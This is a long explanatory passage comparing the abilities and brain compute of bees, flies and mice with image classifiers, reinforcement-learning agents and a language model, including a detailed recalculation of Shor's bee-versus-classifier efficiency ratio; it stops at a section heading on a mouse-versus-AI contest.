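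Cope and colleagues explain the same-or-different results similarly, with a model based on the mushroom bodies, regions of the insect brain that are important for learning. Cells there respond up to 50 percent less when a stimulus repeats. In the model, these cells feed a group of inhibitory neurons with a threshold so high that only a new stimulus can activate them. Those neurons therefore signal that something is new, whatever it looks like. If choosing the new stimulus goes unrewarded, they inhibit the "go" response more strongly, and the model learns to choose the match. If that choice brings sugar, the inhibition weakens, and the model learns to choose the stimulus that differs. Because the signal contains no information about colors or gratings, the rule works immediately on stimuli the model has not encountered before. The model learned about as fast as the bees and scored about as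 well.

Bees use shortcuts in other tasks too. Vasas and Chittka describe a test that seemed to require the concepts "above" and "below", but bees could succeed by inspecting only the bottom part of each pattern. In *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, bumblebees learned to choose the larger or smaller of two shapes. Partway through training they changed to a simpler method, repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and switching when it was no longer rewarded.

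In 2025 a team at the University of Sheffield and Queen Mary University of London extended this kind of explanation to pattern recognition in general. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes the team's model of the bee's visual system, whose neurons become tuned to particular directions and movements through repeated exposure, without any reward. The bee's scanning movements turn a pattern into a sequence of signals that a few active neurons can tell apart. The model was much better at distinguishing a plus sign from a multiplication sign when it scanned only the lower half of each, as real bees do. A small version could also recognize human faces. The headline's claim about AI goes well beyond this evidence, which comes from a few recognition tasks in a simulation.

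Giurfa, who defends a richer view of insect cognition, calls the results of the same-or-different model "particularly attractive" because they show that a simple circuit can support this kind of learning. But he rejects the explanation that bees choose matching stimuli out of flower constancy, the habit of staying with one kind of flower while it pays. He points out that the bees got no reward at the sample, and that constancy could not explain why other bees learned to choose the stimulus that differs. His objection seems right, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about words. A bee that detects novelty and applies a rule to it does have an abstract rule, although one that needs much less computation than the phrase "concept of sameness" suggests.

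The disagreement about number is more substantial. Giurfa, Marcout and colleagues (2022), in *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, found that bees order numbers from left to right by size, and that a number's place on this line depends on the number the bees had learned before. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, dispute the critique, arguing that the earlier analysis of the displays left out low spatial frequencies, which are essential to bee vision, and so may have found a spurious link between spatial frequency and number. "We must put the animal's perspective first," Howard, a co-author, says in Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*. When the team recalculated with the frequencies a bee can see, the results pointed to genuine sensitivity to number.

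This reply weakens the nine-neuron model, which uses only spatial frequency. The reply does less to explain why bees preferred one of two displays that had the same number of shapes. Most likely, bees have some sense of number but use it only when they have no easier cue. Whichever side is right, the task needs very little computing, so a program that counts to four like a bee is weak evidence that a computer rated as powerful as a bee's brain can do what bees do.

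### Finding the way, dancing and learning from others

Outside the laboratory, a foraging bee has to leave the hive, find flowers and return, repeatedly. According to Giurfa, the bee navigates by the sky, prominent landmarks and the look of the landscape. It also measures how far it has flown by how much the image of its surroundings moves across its eyes.

In the mid-1990s Chittka and Geiger set landmarks along the route to a feeder, then changed how many stood between the hive and the feeder's usual distance, so that distance and landmark count indicated different places. Most bees searched at the learned distance, but a clear minority searched near the landmark that matched the count they had learned. According to *Counting insects*, several teams have since repeated the result, one by tracking individual bees in the field with radar. Laboratory experiments that separated number from distance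 found that bees could count at most four landmarks.

A bee that returns from a good food source more than about 100 meters away can tell the others where it is. In the waggle dance, she runs in a straight line on the vertical comb while shaking her body, then circles back and repeats. As *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* explains, the duration of the run indicates the distance, and its angle from straight up indicates the direction relative to the sun. A run 40 degrees to the right of vertical means "fly 40 degrees to the right of the sun". *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that dancers became less precise when followers were scarce, apparently because they moved around more in search of an audience.

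Bees also learn from watching each other. Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, gave bumblebee colonies a box that one push would open. Some bees worked it out alone, though they became less proficient than bees that had a trained demonstrator. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, then made the box harder to open. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, with no reward, before she could push the red tab that uncovered the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one.

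The experimenters needed about two days to teach each of the first demonstrators, and had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside demonstrators for at most 13.3 hours. Five of them learned to open the box, although none had ever been rewarded for the first step. All five had watched demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. Another five observers had demonstrators that made two separate pushes, and none of them succeeded. The experiment is small, and only two of the learners went on to open ten or more boxes alone. Still, it shows that a bee can learn a sequence from another bee that no bee in the three control colonies found.

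An experiment tested whether bumblebees can solve a new problem without a demonstrator. They had to roll a ball under an artificial flower on the ceiling and climb on the ball to drink. In some tests, barriers hid the flower while they moved the ball. Kovac (2026), in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, reports that 16 of 22 bees succeeded and that a few others avoided using the ball by hanging from the ceiling.

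Some of these bees had displaced the ball to get at a reward during their preparation, according to the notes that accompany *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026). They already knew that moving the ball could bring a reward, but they had to work out for themselves where to put it. That is still impressive, but it is a smaller step than the publicity suggests. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes the lead author, Akshaye Bhambore, saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball".

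### Flies

A fruit fly's most demanding skill is flying. It beats its wings about 200 times a second and would tumble without constant correction. Two small vibrating stalks behind the wings, called halteres, sense rotation much as a gyroscope does, and a fly can recover from a sudden knock within a few wingbeats. Vision works more slowly and keeps the fly on course. When a striped drum rotates around a tethered fly, the fly tries to turn with it. In free flight, this response would cancel an unintended turn. Flies can also hold a steady heading relative to the sun over long distances.

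Flies can learn to avoid an odor in a single training session of a few minutes. In the standard experiment, a group of flies smells one odor while receiving electric shocks and then another odor without shocks. When the flies then choose between two tubes, each containing one of the odors, most avoid the odor that came with the shocks.

A male fly courts a female by chasing her, tapping her with his forelegs and vibrating one wing to produce a song, adjusting to her movements as he goes. Males that grow up alone still do all this, but experience can change the behavior. After courting an unreceptive female, a male courts less for some time. Giurfa (2012), in *Social Learning in Insects*, also cites evidence that flies copy the mate choices of other flies, but asks whether this kind of social learning needs anything beyond simple association.

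Much of what a fly does is continuously control its body in moving air, which matters less in the bee's laboratory tasks. A program that learns to link odors to shocks would match only a small part of a fly's abilities. Matching the rest would take a flying machine, or at least a realistic simulation of one.

### Mice and other rodents

Rodents have to find food while avoiding predators. Desert rodents leave more seeds uneaten in a tray in the open than in one under a bush, so they apparently weigh food against danger. A laboratory mouse that has never encountered a bird of prey will freeze or run for shelter when a dark disk grows larger overhead. Laboratory mice can also learn to hunt crickets competently within days of first encountering one.

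The clearest recent test of how mice gather information used vision, one of their weaker senses. Their eyesight is seven to eight times less sharp than a person's, and their eyes lack the small central region that gives people fine detail. EPFL's *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (2026) describes an arena with a screen that showed a three-dimensional scene from the mouse's current position, which an overhead camera tracked 100 times a second. Mice first learned to walk to the side with a white teardrop rather than the side with a black one. The researchers then drew virtual walls in front of both shapes, leaving a gap to see through. In the hardest condition of the first experiment, a mouse could see only 10 percent of each shape from its starting position, but walking closer revealed more, as in a real room.

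The mice went closer before choosing, slowed down and took more winding paths, and some turned back when new evidence came into view. Across five levels of concealment, the less they could see, the closer they went. They moved closer from their first encounter with the walls, so they did not have to learn by trial and error that a better viewpoint would help. In the hardest conditions, the mice that moved closer tended to choose correctly more often, although this correlation does not prove that moving closer caused the better choices.

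### What the animals are born with

Some of these abilities are inherited and others are learned. The waggle dance is both. *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* reports that bees isolated as soon as they emerge as adults can still dance to show where food is, but their directions contain larger errors. The code is therefore inborn, but the dance's precision depends partly on life in the colony. Mice don't have to learn to flee from a growing dark disk. Bees do have to learn to push a blue plastic tab, which their ancestors never did, but they inherit the ability to learn from other bees at a food source.

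Even in a maze, what bees learn is hard to separate from what they bring with them, because foragers arrive with an unknown amount of experience from the field. Giurfa argues that bees choose at random in the first trials, which suggests that they don't already know the answer. But Cope and colleagues see signs of an early preference for the new stimulus in the same experiments.

This makes it hard to compare an animal's learning with the training of a neural network. Suppose every operation in a honeybee's brain counted as training. A summer worker lives for about six weeks, or 3.6 million seconds, and at the central estimate of 1.3e10 FLOP/s her brain would do:

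1.3e10 × 3.6e6 ≈ 4.7e16 FLOP

The image classifier ResNet-152 took about 1e19 FLOP to train, some two hundred times the bee's lifetime total. This doesn't show that bees learn far more efficiently, because the classifier started from random numbers, while the bee started with eyes, a wiring plan, a taste for sugar and a tendency to scan patterns in a useful way. Evolution produced all of these over millions of years, and the bee's lifetime total doesn't include that work. James Marshall, the senior author of the Sheffield study, makes a similar point, describing the bee's small, efficient system as "the result of millions of years of evolution".

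Nobody can simply add evolution's share either, because natural selection doesn't train a brain the way a programmer trains a network. A honeybee's genome has roughly 230 million letters of two bits each, so it holds at most about 460 million bits. That is less than one bit for each of the bee's billion synapses. The genome must instead specify rules for growing a brain and for learning, and the bee's experience must determine the rest. What a bee inherits is therefore more like a good network design than a set of trained parameters.

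The machine's training compute also leaves out the work people did before training. Engineers spent decades trying out network designs, and the models of insect counting succeeded because people chose the right neurons and connections in advance. A fair comparison has to account for what each learner had at the start.

### Four yardsticks

A machine has animal-level competence if it can do the animal's whole range of tasks, not just one, and if it learns them about as quickly and performs them about as robustly.

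**Performance on one task** is the easiest to measure. The standard is the animal's real score, which for a bee in a maze may be only 70 or 75 percent correct. Once a machine matches that score, dividing the compute the animal's brain uses during the task by the compute the machine uses gives an efficiency ratio. This ratio can be badly misleading, because the brain does other work at the same time. The nine-neuron model needs fewer than 200 operations per display, plus under a million to extract the spatial frequencies from an image of 100 by 100 pixels. If a bee looks at a display for one second, her brain does about 1.3e10 operations, more than ten thousand times as many, but in that second it also keeps her in the air, steers her and stores the way home.

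**Breadth of tasks**, or how much of the repertoire one system covers, corrects for this. The list for bees is long and still growing. In *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, for example, bumblebees learned to tell longer flashes of light from shorter ones, although such flashes are not part of their natural environment. Writing a separate small program for each task would not show that one computer with a bee's rating can do them all, unless someone added up the computation the programs need, including the work of choosing between them.

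**Sample efficiency** is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level. The animals needed three trials for a simple association, 60 for the matching rule and two days of coaching for the puzzle box. A figure for a machine, or for a forager caught in the middle of her working life, means little unless the report of the test also says what the learner had learned beforehand.

**Robustness in changed conditions** is how well an ability survives when the test differs from the training. Experimenters changed the colors, shapes or senses involved when testing bees, and hid most of the target when testing mice. The equivalent test for a machine keeps its parameters fixed and changes its surroundings, such as the lighting, wind or objects. A robot that matches an animal's navigation only in the room where its designers tuned it is not robust.

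## Honeybees against an image classifier

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI relies on estimates of brain compute. To support it, she argued that computer vision programs are about as capable as bees at visual tasks and use a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern, checked this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021). She compared honeybees with an image classifier on nearly the same task, using other researchers' published experiments. Her study appears to be the only one made specifically to test a biological anchor on an animal.

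The task is few-shot image classification, in which a learner sees only a few labeled examples of each category and must then sort new images into those categories. A "five-way one-shot" task has five categories and one example of each, so guessing gets a fifth of the answers right. Ordinary image classifiers train on hundreds or thousands of examples per category, so a few-shot task mostly tests how well a learner can apply what it already knows to something new. Shor thought that learning new tasks quickly might matter for transformative AI, whereas a comparison on arithmetic would be useless, because a desktop computer adds two numbers with a single operation and a human brain needs a couple of quadrillion. But Shor admitted that the theoretical case for the task was "not very strong" and chose it mainly because bee researchers and AI researchers had both studied it.

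### Matching pictures in a maze

The bee results come from *Grouping of visual objects by honeybees* (Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2004). The researchers trained bees to fly through three chambers in a row. A sample picture with a three-centimeter hole in the middle hung at the end of the first chamber. A bee flew through the hole into the second chamber, whose far wall was a transparent film with another hole. She could see four pictures through the film, on the back wall of the third chamber, each with a tube at its center. The tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube she landed on as her choice.

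The 16 pictures were divided into four sets, each with one picture of star-shaped flowers, one of round flowers, one of plant stems and one of a landscape. The bees spent two days learning to use the maze and then trained on the first set only. Every ten minutes the researchers changed the sample and shuffled the four choices, so a bee that always went to the same position or the same picture would usually have been wrong. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the picture identical to the sample 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They did as well with the second and third sets, at 62 and 61 percent, without training on them.

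In the test that interested Shor, the sample came from the first set and the four choices came from another set, so no choice was identical to the sample. A bee that had just seen one landscape had to pick out a different landscape. By Shor's reading of the results, the bees again chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, although the researchers had trained them only to find exact matches. In one version of the test, all four choices were new to the bees. The bees could also match color photographs with gray versions of the same kind of scene, so they were not relying on color alone.

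Two controls support the result. When all four choices were the same picture, the bees chose at random, so they could not smell which tube held the sugar. Bees could also learn to tell apart the most similar pictures within a category, choosing correctly 63 to 78 percent of the time where chance was 50 percent. The bees in the maze were therefore grouping pictures that bees can tell apart. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a bee compares simpler features, such as symmetry or the presence of a horizon, and did not claim that it has a concept of a landscape.

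The bees kept getting sugar during the tests because otherwise they might have stopped coming. The researchers kept each test to about two visits per bee and put at least 40 minutes of ordinary training between tests. But they repeated the tests, and each bee made about 28 visits to each version of the category test, so the bees could have learned something during testing.

### The classifier

Shor used an image classifier from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). A neural network called ResNet-12 turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and a simple linear classifier uses the few labeled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. The researchers trained the program on thousands of small tasks, each with five categories drawn at random, and adjusted the network so that boundaries drawn from a few examples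 would sort the remaining images correctly. They then tested it on categories that were not in the training tasks.

Shor chose a test with small images because the bees could not see their pictures well. Shor estimates that a honeybee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels, and that a picture in the third chamber, seen from the second, filled only about 20 by 20 of them. The closest standard test, CIFAR-FS, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in a hundred categories. Lee and colleagues' program got 72.8 percent right on its five-way one-shot classification.

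The bees chose among four pictures and the program among five categories, so their scores are not directly comparable. Using a simple model of a chooser that errs at a fixed rate on each option, Shor estimated that 60 percent with four options corresponds to about 55 percent with five. Shor had picked the program because it had the lowest score on a public ranking, where results ran from about 70 to 90 percent, but it still did much better than the bees. The two sets of images may not be equally hard. Shor suspected that the bees' were harder, since two of their four categories were flowers. But the bees' landscapes all had blue sky above green or brown bush, and their plants all had a green stem, so a program written for those 16 pictures might need very little computation.

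### A ratio of about a thousand

For the bee, Shor began with the central brain-compute estimate of 1.3e10 FLOP/s given earlier. The mushroom bodies hold about a third of a honeybee's neurons, and Shor took them to be the part of the brain that does most of the work in this task. That left 4e9 FLOP/s. Shor then assumed that a bee takes five seconds to choose:

4e9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2e10 FLOP

For the network, Shor started from a published figure of 5e8 FLOP for ResNet-18, a similar network with 18 layers, and scaled it down for depth and image size:

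5e8 × (12/18) × (32/122)² ≈ 2e7 FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives an efficiency ratio of about 1,000.

The 122 in the second formula should be 112, the width in pixels of the images behind the ResNet-18 figure. Correcting it raises the network's estimated cost to 2.7e7 FLOP and lowers the ratio to about 740, a small change given the other uncertainties. The scaling rule is a much bigger problem. A layer's cost also depends on how many features it computes at each position in the image, and on how many positions there are. Lee and colleagues' network computes more features per position than ResNet-18. As *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) points out, it has more parameters than ResNet-18 despite having fewer layers. It also keeps the image at full size for its first three layers, while ResNet-18 shrinks a 112-pixel image to 28 by 28 positions before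 its main layers begin.

The cost can be worked out from the published design. A layer with filters of 3 by 3 pixels needs

9 × features in × features out × positions

multiplications, each followed by an addition. Adding up all the layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 features in the four blocks, gives about 5.2e8 per image. The same widths imply 12.4 million parameters, which is the number that *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) lists for this type of network, so the count is probably right. At 5.2e8 operations per image, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 40.

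But an efficiency ratio should compare systems that do a task equally well, and this network is much better than the bees. Lee and colleagues also list the score of an older, simpler network with four layers of 64 features. It averages the features of each category's examples and picks the category with the nearest average. It gets 55.5 percent on the same test, almost the same as the bees' converted score. By the same formula, it needs 1.4e7 operations per image, which gives a ratio of about 1,400. Shor's thousand was therefore a fair estimate, but for a different network from the one Shor used.

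### How far the ratio can move

The estimate of the bee's computation is less certain than the network's because Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a bee took to choose. Shor reasoned that about ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute test, which allows 30 seconds per visit, and guessed that the choice took five of those seconds. If a bee decided in half a second, its computation would be a tenth as large, both in total and relative to the network's.

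A trial in the maze also involves five pictures, the sample and four choices, while Shor counted the network's computation for only one. A network doing the bee's job would need to process all five, which cuts the ratio by another factor of five. Other corrections would raise the ratio. Shor left out the bee's optic lobes, which process the image before any signal reaches the mushroom bodies, much as the network's early layers do. Counting the bee's whole brain would triple its total.

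Uncertainty about the brain-compute estimate matters more than any of this. Estimates for the bee range from 2e8 to 1.1e12 FLOP/s, and the ratio changes in proportion. The table below counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, as the ResNet-18 figure does. Counting them separately would halve every ratio.

| Assumptions | Bee (FLOP) | Network (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
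| Shor's figures | 2e10 | 2e7 | 1,000 |
| Lee and colleagues' network, counted layer by layer | 2e10 | 5.2e8 | 40 |
| Four-layer network that scores about as well as the bees | 2e10 | 1.4e7 | 1,400 |
| The same, if the bee decides in half a second | 2e9 | 1.4e7 | 140 |
| The same, if the network also processes all five pictures | 2e9 | 7e7 | 30 |
| Four-layer network, five seconds, lowest brain-compute estimate | 3e8 | 1.4e7 | 20 |
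| Four-layer network, five seconds, highest brain-compute estimate | 1.8e12 | 1.4e7 | 130,000 |

For the four-layer network, the ratio drops below one only with the lowest brain estimate, the half-second choice and the five pictures combined. So a machine with far less than a bee's rated computing power can probably match a bee at this task, which supports the sufficiency claim, but only for this task.

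Shor thought the comparison somewhat supported using brain-compute estimates in forecasts, because a thousandfold gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in those estimates. In Shor's view, a much larger gap would have made the estimates suspect. This is a lenient test, since it treats even a thousandfold gap as rough agreement.

### What the bees' defenders say

Most criticism of the study is that it is unfair to the bees. A bee can fly, navigate, dance and tell flowers apart, while the network can only sort small images. Shor agreed that this was probably the largest bias in the comparison and did not know how to correct for it. A commenter on the post added that if a bee only had to do this task to survive, evolution would probably have found a way to do it with far fewer neurons.

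Shor's partial answer used Carlsmith's guess that people use between 0.3 and 10 percent of their visual cortex to classify images. Applying those shares to a bee's mushroom bodies cuts the ratio for the four-layer network from 1,400 to between 4 and 140. The ratio still favors the network, but nobody has measured what share of its brain a bee uses to process a picture in a maze, and a guess about human vision is a weak substitute.

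Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post for his newsletter, thought that the bias accounted for a factor of about 50. Shor's naive conclusion had been that a transformative model might need a thousand times less compute than a human brain, and Shah's "wild" guess was 20 times less. He argued that a transformative model would also benefit from not having to do everything a person does, but much less so, because transformative work probably takes a broad understanding of the world. The direction of his correction seems right. The factor of 50 is a judgment with no calculation behind it, and it is smaller than the combined uncertainty about the bee's brain and how long she looks at a picture.

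Shah also doubted that the network would cope with very different images, such as stylized drawings, and presumed that bees would. Another commenter remembered bees as surprisingly bad at abstract shapes, but Shor replied that they are quite good at them, citing an experiment in which bees sorted abstract figures by symmetry with about 85 percent accuracy. The network's lead is probably narrower than its score suggests, but nobody has run the same program on symmetrical figures, flowers and landscapes.

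The bees learned from far fewer examples than the network did. They needed about 80 rewarded visits with four pictures to learn the matching rule, and then applied it to whole categories without being taught to. Lee and colleagues trained the version of their network that scored 72.8 percent on 48,000 images in 80 categories. Over 21,000 practice tasks of 55 images each, it processed more than a million images, counting repeats, before its test. Shor replied that the bees may have started with more relevant knowledge, from evolution and from life outdoors. The bees had foraged before, and meadows contain flowers and plant stems, but they would rarely have seen these from the angles in the photographs. They also did no better on flowers than on the other pictures.

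Shor suggested that a bee's learning during her lifetime may resemble the way a large language model such as GPT-3 learns from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Evolution would then correspond to training. On that view, the bee's 80 visits are fairly compared with the single example per category that the network gets in a test, and the network's million images with evolution's millions of years.

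**Training compute.** Another commenter objected that most of the computation in machine learning goes into training, so that the hardware needed might be closer to the figure for the bee. The published details allow a rough check. Training on an image costs about three times as much as classifying it, so 1.2 million images at 5.2e8 operations each come to:

1.2e6 × 5.2e8 × 3 ≈ 2e15 operations

That is about a twenty-fifth of a bee's lifetime total of 4.7e16 FLOP. Even with training included, the classifier used less computation than the bee, although this comparison leaves out evolution and the engineers' design work.

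**Motivation.** Shah's last point was that a bee may know the right answer and still go somewhere else. She might be able to classify 90 percent of the pictures correctly but land on the right one only 60 percent of the time. Some evidence supports this. Bees scored about 60 percent whether they had to find an identical picture or only one of the same kind, so something other than the difficulty of categories limited their scores. Shor blamed poor eyesight, since the pictures would have looked tiny and blurred from the second chamber. Individual scores also varied. Two bees whose results Zhang and colleagues list separately scored between 57 and 85 percent on the category tests, depending on the set of pictures.

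If the bees' real ability is closer to 75 percent than to 60, the better network is the right comparison, and the ratio is about 40 instead of 1,400. This uncertainty is the main reason to treat the ratio as a range.

A commenter also wondered whether anyone could do well with images so small. Shor answered that the best programs already got about 90 percent on CIFAR-FS, so the bees were far below what is possible with such images, at least if the bees' pictures were about as hard.

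### Smaller and newer classifiers

The network in the study dates from 2019, and researchers have since built better ones. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* lists one-shot scores on CIFAR-FS of up to 77 percent by 2022. The network with the top score had 36.5 million parameters, three times as many as ResNet-12, but better training methods had raised ResNet-12 to 75.5 percent. Accuracy improved by a few points with the same amount of computation, which changes the ratio very little.

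Other researchers made the networks smaller. *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* cut ResNet-12 from 12.4 million to 8 million parameters and lost less than one percentage point on a related task, in which new categories arrive in stages. *PEFSL* (2024) runs few-shot classification on a small embedded chip. Its network is a ResNet-9, which is a ResNet-12 without the last block, and it starts with 16 features per position instead of 64. If the later blocks widen in the same proportions as in Lee and colleagues' network, it needs about 2.4e7 operations for a 32-pixel image, less than a twentieth as many as theirs. Commenters on Shor's post also suggested ways to reduce computation, such as using less precise numbers and dropping parameters close to zero. One estimated a reduction of ten times or more with little loss of accuracy.

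Small networks have not become much more accurate. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports a compact network that scores 52.8 percent on one-shot miniImageNet, a harder test with larger images. In 2019 Lee and colleagues measured 53.5 percent on that test for the plain four-layer design. The training procedures differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a specialized classifier as accurate as a bee still needs about as much computation as it did when Shor made the comparison.

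Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer program. Shor thought that CLIP or Image GPT, two more general OpenAI models, would be interesting to test because they can take on new tasks without retraining. Such a test would partly answer the complaint that the network does only one thing. It would also give a much lower ratio, since general models use far more computation per image than ResNet-12 does. A critic who demands a machine that is both broad and small has to concede that breadth takes more computation, and the bee study doesn't show how much more.

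### A moth's circuit learns to read digits

The bees' advantage in learning from few examples might come from the design of an insect's brain and not only from inherited knowledge about flowers. Delahunt and Kutz tested a version of this idea in *Putting a bug in ML* (2018) by giving a machine-learning task to MothNet, a program that imitates the part of a hawk moth's brain that learns smells.

In the moth, signals from the antennae reach about 60 units in a region called the antennal lobe, which sharpen the signal by inhibiting one another. The antennal lobe connects at random to about 4,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies, of which only a small fraction respond to any given smell. These pass their signals to a few dozen output neurons. When the moth tastes sugar, a neuron releases the chemical octopamine throughout the circuit, and connections between neurons that are active at the same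 time grow stronger:

change in connection strength = growth rate × firing rate of neuron A × firing rate of neuron B

Connections to the output neurons weaken if they are inactive during training. Each connection in this circuit changes only according to what happens at its two ends, whereas ordinary neural networks correct each connection with an error signal that travels backward.

Delahunt and Kutz replaced smells with handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They shrank each image, kept 85 of its pixels and fed one pixel to each unit of the antennal lobe, so the model had no information about which pixels were next to each other. The model had 2,550 neurons in its mushroom body and one output neuron for each digit. After training on one to ten examples of each digit, it classified 70 to 80 percent of new digits correctly, up from about 15 percent before training. With fewer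 than ten examples per digit, it was more accurate than several standard methods, including ordinary neural networks. Those methods overtook it at 30 to 100 examples per digit, because its average accuracy never got much beyond 75 percent.

The result is weaker than it looks, because Delahunt and Kutz got those scores by comparing the output neurons' responses with their typical responses to each digit, measured on a separate set of 15 labeled examples of each. A learner that really had only one example of each digit could not do this. Simply picking the output neuron that responded most strongly gave 47 percent with one example per digit, instead of 72. By that rule, MothNet beat an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer when each had one example per digit, and was about equal to it with more. Delahunt and Kutz report both sets of numbers and acknowledge that the more accurate rule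 is not practical when examples are really scarce.

Even 47 percent is well above the 10 percent expected from guessing, and MothNet reached it without any earlier training on similar images. Programs designed for one-shot learning had first trained on 24,000 images of letters and other characters. The researchers estimated that one of these programs would have scored 44 percent on the same stripped-down digits. An earlier model of a honeybee's mushroom bodies also learned MNIST digits and passed 80 percent, but it needed 200 to 2,000 examples of each digit.

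MothNet is also tiny. Even if every unit connected to every neuron in the next layer, one pass would take fewer than 250,000 multiplications. The simulation tracks firing rates over time, so it repeats that work at many time steps, and the total computation is higher. Still, nothing in the result suggests that learning quickly from a few examples requires much computation. It seems to depend on a sparse layer of neurons and a fast learning rule. When Delahunt and Kutz let too many mushroom-body neurons respond at once, training strengthened connections for every digit and the model confused them. When too few responded, its outputs became unreliable. Accuracy was best when 5 to 20 percent of the neurons were active, close to the 5 to 15 percent that biologists commonly observe in living brains.

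## Mice against learning agents and language models

The bee comparison combined two experiments that different people designed for different purposes, so much of the argument about it was over whether the tasks matched. Researchers who work with mice have removed part of that doubt by giving the same task to animals and programs. The tasks have included a maze, a search for a target in a virtual landscape, and a chase by a robot. A fourth comparison turns nine standard rodent tests into text for language models and takes the animals' scores from older publications.

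Most of the programs learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward.

### Learning a maze in the dark

The maze comes from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), for which Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse cage to a set of dark corridors. The entrance corridor splits in two, and each branch splits again, for six levels in all, which gives 64 dead ends. One dead end had a port that gave a drop of water when a mouse poked it, then nothing for 90 seconds. Ten thirsty mice each spent one night free to move between the cage and the maze, with no training and no experimenter in the room.

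All ten mice found the water port in less than 2,000 seconds. The shortest route from the entrance takes six correct decisions, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would get all six right about once in 729 tries. The rate of wrong turns fell by almost two thirds over the first ten drinks. Late in the night, about three quarters of the trips to water had no wrong turns, and the fastest took two seconds.

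The mice learned the way home even sooner. Nearly every animal went to a dead end on its first trip into the maze and then walked straight out. Experienced mice probably didn't find the water by following scent trails. When the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees, so that any scent marks would lead to the opposite dead end, three of four mice still went to the correct water port on their first entry.

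At least five of the ten thirsty mice also improved abruptly. After about 35 minutes in the maze, one of them suddenly began to take long direct routes to the water from all over the maze, five times as often as before. Rosenberg and colleagues thought these jumps challenged conventional models of reinforcement learning, in which each reward changes behavior only slightly. Reddy has since proposed a way for reinforcement learning to produce such jumps, in *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning*.

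The mice explored the maze more efficiently than a random walker would, mostly because of four simple habits, such as a preference for alternating left and right turns. A mouse visited about 83 dead ends, counting repeats, before it had seen half of the maze's 64, while a simulated walker that turned at random needed about 139 visits. A simulated walker that had the same habits and remembered only its last turn was about 87 percent as efficient as the mice.

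How fast mice learn depends heavily on the task. In a common laboratory experiment, a mouse turns a small steering wheel to show on which side a light appeared. Mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to learn this single yes-or-no association, and even then their accuracy is only two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Rosenberg and colleagues compared this task with learning the labyrinth by counting bits, the number of yes-or-no choices that a learner has to get right. Mice learned about 10 bits an hour in the labyrinth and less than 1 bit a month at the wheel, a difference of several thousandfold. A comparison of sample efficiency between mice and machines can therefore favor either one, depending on whether the task is something mice do in the wild.

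### A network and a language model in the same maze

For *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (2025), Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the labyrinth on a computer. Seventeen people played it as a video game, seeing only a tile and a half ahead. They collected an average of 16.4 rewards in an hour, compared with 18.6 for the mice. Some people followed the walls, a trick they already knew for solving mazes, which slowed them down.

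The researchers then tried a Deep Q-Network, which is a neural network that learns to predict how much reward each possible action will bring. They also tried o1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, which received each situation as a text prompt. For both programs, the input at each step showed only whether the squares in front, behind, left and right held a wall, a reward or nothing. Neither program collected any rewards.

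The network probably did poorly because the junctions look alike. An agent that reacts only to the squares around it can't tell a junction where it should turn left from one where it should turn right. A mouse in a dark, symmetrical maze has the same problem, and apparently solves it by keeping track of its own movements. The language model's prompt, by contrast, contained everything it had seen and done so far, so in principle it could have worked out where it was.

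The researchers next gave both programs their coordinates and the direction they were facing. With that help, the network learned the best path in 100,000 steps, which took about a minute on one graphics processor. At the people's speed of 1.5 tiles a second, that many steps would take up to 18 hours. The mice had to work out their own position and were still choosing perfect routes within their first hour, so the network needed nearly twenty times as much experience to solve an easier version of the problem.

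It did not need more computation. At the central estimate of 1.6e12 FLOP/s for a mouse's brain, an hour in the maze takes about 6e15 FLOP. A V100 at full speed would do that much in a minute, and a network this small uses only a fraction of that speed.

The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than mice or people in a similar time. The run ended because the record of past moves had reached the model's input limit. It took about seven hours and cost $15, or 42 seconds and 2.5 cents a step. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since Guimarães and colleagues tested only one, through a single text interface. They also point out that programs with built-in knowledge of how grid mazes work can solve this one easily, so the network's success isn't evidence of broad navigational skill.

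### The Mouse vs. AI contest

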